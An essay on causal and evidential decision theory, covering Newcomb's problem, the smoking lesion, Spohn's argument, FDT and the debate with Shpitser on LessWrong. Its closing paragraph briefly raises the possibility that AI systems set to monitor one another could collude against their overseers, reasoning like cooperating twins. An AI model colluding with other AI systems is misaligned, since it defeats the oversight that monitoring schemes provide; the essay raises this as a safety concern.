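Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later gave an evidentialist account of causality itself. On his account, all that matters about a causal diagram, for the purpose of making decisions, is which variables it makes independent of which. He imagines a diagram that includes the agent and all the computation behind her decision X. If she conditions on every input Z to that decision, X can't tell her anything more about its own causes, so for any outcome Y:

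P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | do(X), Z)

EDT and CDT then recommend the same action. This is the post to which Shpitser objected that A → B → C and A ← B ← C match the same statistical beliefs. Christiano's answer was to include the decision as a variable. In the graph decision → A → B → C, the decision is correlated with C, but in decision → A ← B ← C it isn't. Applied to smoking, the two stories become:

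my decision → smoking → lesion → cancer

my decision → smoking ← lesion → cancer

Your decision is evidence about cancer only in the first story, so the two stories no longer have the same joint distribution and EDT can distinguish them. This is the best answer to Shpitser in any of the threads. He objected that no practical decision theory puts the agent inside the diagram like this. Hospital records also don't include a decision you haven't made yet, so your beliefs about that variable have to come from elsewhere.

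The statistician Dawid uses a similar device, though not to defend EDT. He adds a variable F for the regime, which records whether someone set the treatment or it came about in the usual way. He then states which probabilities stay the same when the regime changes. In the stomach cancer example, he would need to assume that the hidden trait is equally common in both regimes, that the gut bacteria depend only on the treatment, and that cancer depends only on the trait and the bacteria. From assumptions like these, he derives the front-door formula by ordinary conditional independence, without do( ) and without imagining that anyone intervenes on the bacteria. An evidentialist could treat "I choose the dose" as another regime, but she would still need the assumptions, which play the same role as the arrows in Shpitser's graph.

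Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, go further and say that causal inference doesn't need special causal notation. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so larger doses go with longer headaches even if aspirin does nothing. They write down one joint distribution for the people in the survey and a hypothetical person whose dose someone else assigns. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both settings, that dose and severity affect headache length in the same way, and that the assigned dose is independent of severity. From these assumptions, they can calculate the effect of aspirin using ordinary probability theory.

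Mlodozeniec and colleagues think people who deny that statistics can answer causal questions are using "statistical" to mean only associations among the observed variables. If so, Shpitser is right that the joint distribution of the records can't answer causal questions, but wrong if he means that no joint distribution can. Like Shpitser, they also warn that anyone who derives the hypothetical setting from a graph of the observed setting can't freely swap that graph for another with the same independences.

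Other comments under Christiano's post raised practical difficulties, including one with prediction markets that estimate what will happen if politicians adopt a policy. Suppose governments adopt emergency lending mainly when a crisis is coming. The market will then predict bad results if they adopt it, even if the lending helps, and a voter who relies on the forecast will oppose a good policy. The same problem arises in the HAART example, where doctors rather than politicians make the choice.

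Another comment pointed out that people can't introspect on everything that influences their decisions. An agent can't condition on inputs she doesn't know about, and EDT gives her no reason to ignore what her act reveals about them. The tickle defence had the same difficulty. Sjölander considers the opposite extreme, in which everything about an individual is fixed. An act then has the same utility for her whether she chose it or someone imposed it, so the distinction between causal and evidential utility makes little sense.

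Sjölander also proves that if everyone in a population follows CDT, they do at least as well on average as they would if everyone followed EDT. The proof assumes that people have correct beliefs and that a decision theory affects them only through the acts it recommends. But he defines EDT's probabilities as population averages, so the result counts against the EDT that Shpitser describes and not against nshepperd's.

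### When the best choice is to do nothing

Vassend's main argument for CDT uses an everyday case, with no lesions, predictors or misleading records. You own a computer that works most of the time, and you don't know how to repair it. Leaving it alone won't change the chance that it works, and tampering with it will lower that chance. Both claims seem obvious, and together they imply that you should leave it alone. Vassend argues that EDT can't accept both.

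In his formal version, a machine works only when a part X is in the same position as another part U, which normally controls it. Suppose U is in each of its two positions half the time and X matches it 90% of the time. Left alone, the machine works 90% of the time. If you fix X in either position by hand, U no longer controls it, and the machine works only 50% of the time.

The natural way to state the first claim in EDT's terms is P(works | I leave it alone) = P(works). But P(works) is an average over everything you might do, weighted by how likely you are to do each thing. If you are equally likely to leave the machine alone, fix X in one position or fix it in the other, P(works) is (90% + 50% + 50%) / 3, or about 63%. Leaving it alone then raises the probability to 90%. The two claims can both be true only if you are already certain that you will leave it alone. Conditioning on confounders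 doesn't help, because there are none between your act and the outcome.

EDT still makes the right choice, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend objects that an evidentialist can't base her expectations about the computer on its track record alone, because she must also allow for what she might do to it. CDT lets her consider the machine separately from her choices, which is convenient, but the evidentialist's position doesn't seem unreasonable. If there is a real chance that you will open the case with a screwdriver this week, you should be less confident that the computer will work next week.

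## Does causal decision theory solve Newcomb's problem with the right graph?

Shpitser gave two answers that seem to conflict. In the ice cream thread, he said that CDT can't even express Newcomb's problem, because it can't describe "counterfactually linked decisions" such as your choice and Omega's prediction of it. He compared this to EDT's inability to represent confounders. He thought the remedy was to extend CDT's language, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory does. In that theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of every copy or simulation of your reasoning. But in the later exchange with Caspar Oesterheld, Shpitser wrote that "CDT solves Newcomb just fine with the right graph".

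He supported the later statement with a link to a recorded talk. Elsewhere on LessWrong he shared the same recording with a summary that sounds like his earlier statement, saying that CDT fails on Newcomb's problem because it doesn't represent the situation properly, and that EDT doesn't either. So his view probably didn't change, only his use of "CDT". CDT fails as philosophers usually apply it, but the same formula succeeds when applied to a better model. He told Oesterheld that representing the situation correctly is the confusing part of Newcomb's problem, and that you can solve it by playing with graphs.

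### Three ways to model the problem

Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Your make-up, meaning your beliefs, habits and way of deciding, leads you to one choice or the other, and Omega predicts the choice by examining your make-up:

choice ← make-up → prediction

choice → money ← prediction

CDT usually intervenes on the choice, which deletes the arrow from make-up to choice. Your expected winnings then depend on how likely you think it is that you have the make-up of a one-boxer:

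| Probability that you have a one-boxer's make-up | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one in every row. But a woman who is sure she is a one-boxer calculates that taking both would bring her $991,000, although people who take both win $11,000 on average.

Intervening on the make-up in the same graph changes both the prediction and the choice, because both of its arrows remain. The expected payoffs are then the same as EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

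This assumes that the make-up fully determines the choice and that the errors are Omega's. If Omega reads everyone's make-up perfectly but people act out of character 1% of the time, the figures are $1,000,010 and $990, and the recommendation is the same.

A LessWrong commenter, not Shpitser, suggested a different graph:

choice → prediction → money

choice → money

Intervening on the choice here gives $990,000 and $11,000 again. The commenter argued that deleting the link between choice and prediction contradicts the problem's description, in which Omega predicts reliably. Someone else objected that arrows should follow physical causation, and that an action can't cause an earlier prediction without time travel. The commenter accepted this and counted any perfect predictor as a time traveller.

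An example from a LessWrong discussion, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, tests the extra arrow from choice to prediction. Omega sees that you are a one-boxer and fills the box. Then someone called Mentok takes control of you and forces you to take both boxes. Unless Omega foresaw Mentok too, the million is still in the box. Mentok intervened on your choice without changing the prediction, so the arrow is wrong as a description of physical causes.

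Hardly anyone disputes the remaining graph, which includes your make-up. Under this graph, the best choice is to take both boxes if you intervene on the choice and one box if you intervene on your make-up. Shpitser's phrase "the right graph" is therefore a little misleading, since most of the disagreement is about which variable in the graph you control when you decide.

### Spohn's argument

Shpitser said the idea wasn't original and credited the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with something similar. Spohn explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976. He used to accept the standard explanation of why two-boxers aren't rich, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. He came to find it self-pitying and looked for a way to take one box without giving up CDT.

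Spohn's argument is easiest to follow in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you later drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to. Spohn replies that this assumes you decide at noon. If you decide tonight, which includes refusing to reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink, and then do it.

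Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. He separates the decision, a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, from the act of taking the boxes. Ellery Eells had also made this distinction, but he supposed that some unknown factor caused both the decision and the prediction, so his tickle defence recommends taking both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision the common cause of the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box causes Omega to predict it.

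Removing the decision from Spohn's graph leaves a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. The arrow means only that one decision caused both. Spohn explicitly rules out backward causation, though the commenter, whose own arrow looks just the same, took him to be defending it.

The direction of the shadow arrow is harder to justify. Spohn's ordinary rule for removing a common cause draws an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. CDT would delete that arrow and recommend taking both boxes. So Spohn changes the rule and draws the arrow from the act to the decision's other effects, regardless of which comes first. He argues that the timing of a side effect shouldn't change its place in the causal structure. This is reasonable if you are choosing between decisions rather than acts, but since the arrow's direction depends on that assumption,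 the arrow can't be an independent reason to accept it.

Spohn also admits that his argument has a weak point. In the usual story, you learn about the boxes only after Omega has made its prediction, so it's unclear how your decision could have caused that prediction. He answers that you may have been committed to one box all along, and that deliberating only reveals this, just as you believed that there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. But it's hard to see how you can choose a commitment by discovering that you already had it. Spohn's argument doesn't help someone who deliberates and finds that she was always going to take both boxes.

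### What makes a problem "Newcomb-like"?

Shpitser calls a problem Newcomb-like if your decision algorithm influences the world through something other than your decision. In Newcomb's problem it does so through Omega's prediction. In the smoking lesion it doesn't, because the lesion affects how you decide but how you decide has no effect on the lesion:

lesion → decision algorithm → smoking

lesion → cancer

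Intervening on the algorithm doesn't change the risk of cancer, so the rule that leads you to take one box also leads you to smoke. It also leads you to choose vanilla in Newcomb's Soda, since your way of deciding doesn't influence which soda you drank.

How Omega makes its predictions matters too. A commenter under an earlier LessWrong post, *Decision theory*, imagines an Omega that looks only at the colour of a dot on your forehead. A red dot is a perfect sign of a brain disorder that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot is a perfect sign of a working brain. The dots predict everyone's choice, but your reasoning can't change your dot, so you should take both boxes.

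*Functional Decision Theory* offers a good argument for treating predictors and lesions differently. Before Omega makes its prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a binding commitment to take one box, because signing would cause Omega to fill that box, but she would refuse a commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

But Shpitser's criterion depends on where the decision algorithm ends. Suppose the lesion were part of the brain circuitry that turns your reasons into actions. Evaluating your options by imagining different circuitry would then mean imagining yourself with and without the lesion, and abstaining would look better. Spohn considers a related case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking, and concludes that you should neither smoke nor want to. To get smoking as the answer in the original puzzle, we also have to assume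 that the lesion is outside the algorithm, which is the natural reading.

Oesterheld defined "Newcomb-like" differently, as any problem on which EDT and CDT disagree about either the best action or the probabilities. By this definition the smoking lesion is Newcomb-like, if one ignores the tickle defence. The argument had started with Oesterheld's claim that P(s | do(a)) and P(s | a) are equal in problems that are not Newcomb-like. Shpitser called this "trivially not true". The claim is false under Shpitser's definition, with the smoking lesion as a counterexample, but true by definition if "Newcomb-like" means that the probabilities differ. Oesterheld concluded that they disagreed only about terminology.

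Oesterheld's definition makes nearly every real decision Newcomb-like in theory, since something always causes your actions. If you raise your hand now, the world a year ago must have been in a state that would lead you to raise it. But you have no idea whether such worlds are better for you, so the connection doesn't affect what EDT recommends.

Another of Oesterheld's remarks counts more strongly against the idea that Newcomb's problem favours CDT. If you identify yourself with the variable that causes both the choice and the prediction, and nothing in the model causes that variable, then conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same result, so EDT and CDT both take one box. The two theories differ only when something causes the variable you identify with, as the lesion does.

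### Where each theory intervenes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) states these differences more exactly. It gives every variable in a causal graph a "mechanism", a further variable that sets how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem the mechanism of the prediction depends on that rule. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory*, intervenes on the rule.

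MacDermott and colleagues also ask what else would change if you changed a decision rule. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and a twin who reasons exactly as you do sit in separate rooms. You each get $1,000,000 if you both cooperate and $1,000 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Physically altering the rule in your head would not alter your twin's, so you gain $1,000 by defecting. But if the abstract algorithm you both follow had a different output, you would both act differently, so cooperating is worth $999,000 more than defecting. They call the first kind of dependence physical causation and the second logical causation.

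Their other distinction is between "updateful" theories, which take account of what the agent has observed, and "updateless" ones, which choose the best rule without doing so. It matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where Omega puts in the million if it predicts that you would take one box on seeing it full. The combinations give six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
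|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Shpitser's comments don't show which row he would choose. His praise for timeless decision theory suggests FDT. But he also credits Spohn, whose full graphs contain only ordinary causal arrows, and that suggests something closer to physical causation.

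The choice matters to a researcher who wants to learn causal effects from data. To test ordinary CDT, the researcher could assign acts to people at random, in a way that Omega couldn't foresee, and would find that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. To test updateless CDT, the researcher could assign decision rules at random before Omega looks, and would find averages of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Nobody knows what experiment would reveal the effect of changing an abstract algorithm, which MacDermott and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem for FDT. Shpitser had demanded that nshepperd say what data a decision rule needs and how to get an answer from them, and FDT doesn't yet meet that demand.

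### Is it still causal decision theory?

When nshepperd repaired EDT, Shpitser replied that the result was CDT. One can similarly object that a CDT that takes one box is no longer CDT. A LessWrong member who heard about Spohn's paper hoped it wouldn't be "a case of changing CDT and calling the result CDT".

The commenter who drew the arrow from choice to prediction answered that CDT is a rule for using P(outcome | do(action)) once you have it, and that how you get it is a separate matter. But nshepperd defended EDT with the same argument, so anyone who accepts it for CDT should accept it for EDT as well.

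Shpitser had told nshepperd that anyone who uses causal calculus is using CDT or an extension of it. That makes his two statements about Newcomb's problem consistent, but also makes "CDT solves Newcomb" a much weaker claim than it sounds. The CDT that most philosophers discuss evaluates an act by its effects, and it still recommends taking both boxes.

Spohn makes a better case for keeping the name "causal decision theory". He denies that evidence matters in general, and says that people with a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke should smoke. He makes an exception only where the decision itself is the common cause, and he can justify it with ordinary causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares, who list Spohn among their forerunners, present FDT as an entirely new theory, which seems a clearer way to describe a change in what the agent is choosing.

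Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that causal graphs can settle Newcomb's problem. In the technical sense, an intervention on your choice needs a cause independent of your make-up. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz points out that if your make-up fully determines what you do, there is no such cause, yet you still make a choice. A random electrical disturbance in your muscles could count as an intervention, but it wouldn't be something you did. In a follow-up, *IDT again*, he adds that you should expect Omega to have predicted whatever you actually decide, so your decision can hardly be independent of your make-up. A theory built on standard causal models then seems to recommend taking one box. Shpitser would welcome this result, but Schwarz takes it as a reason to doubt that such models belong in decision theory, because the recommendation would rest on a mere correlation.

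### Shpitser's later verdict

Shpitser later said he didn't think "any of this stuff is interesting, or relevant for AI safety", recalling a talk he had given "ages ago" at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on solving Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs. He pointed instead to research that uses causal ideas to study algorithmic fairness and the robustness of models. He added that people who wanted to worry about the end of the world could worry about climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism.

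MacDermott and colleagues disagree with Shpitser about the relevance of Newcomb's problem. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but AI systems can be copied or have their code inspected, so they may often face such problems. Some safety proposals have AI systems monitor one another, and systems that reason like the cooperating twins in the twin prisoner's dilemma might collude against their overseers. Shpitser dismisses the problem briefly and doesn't address this possibility.
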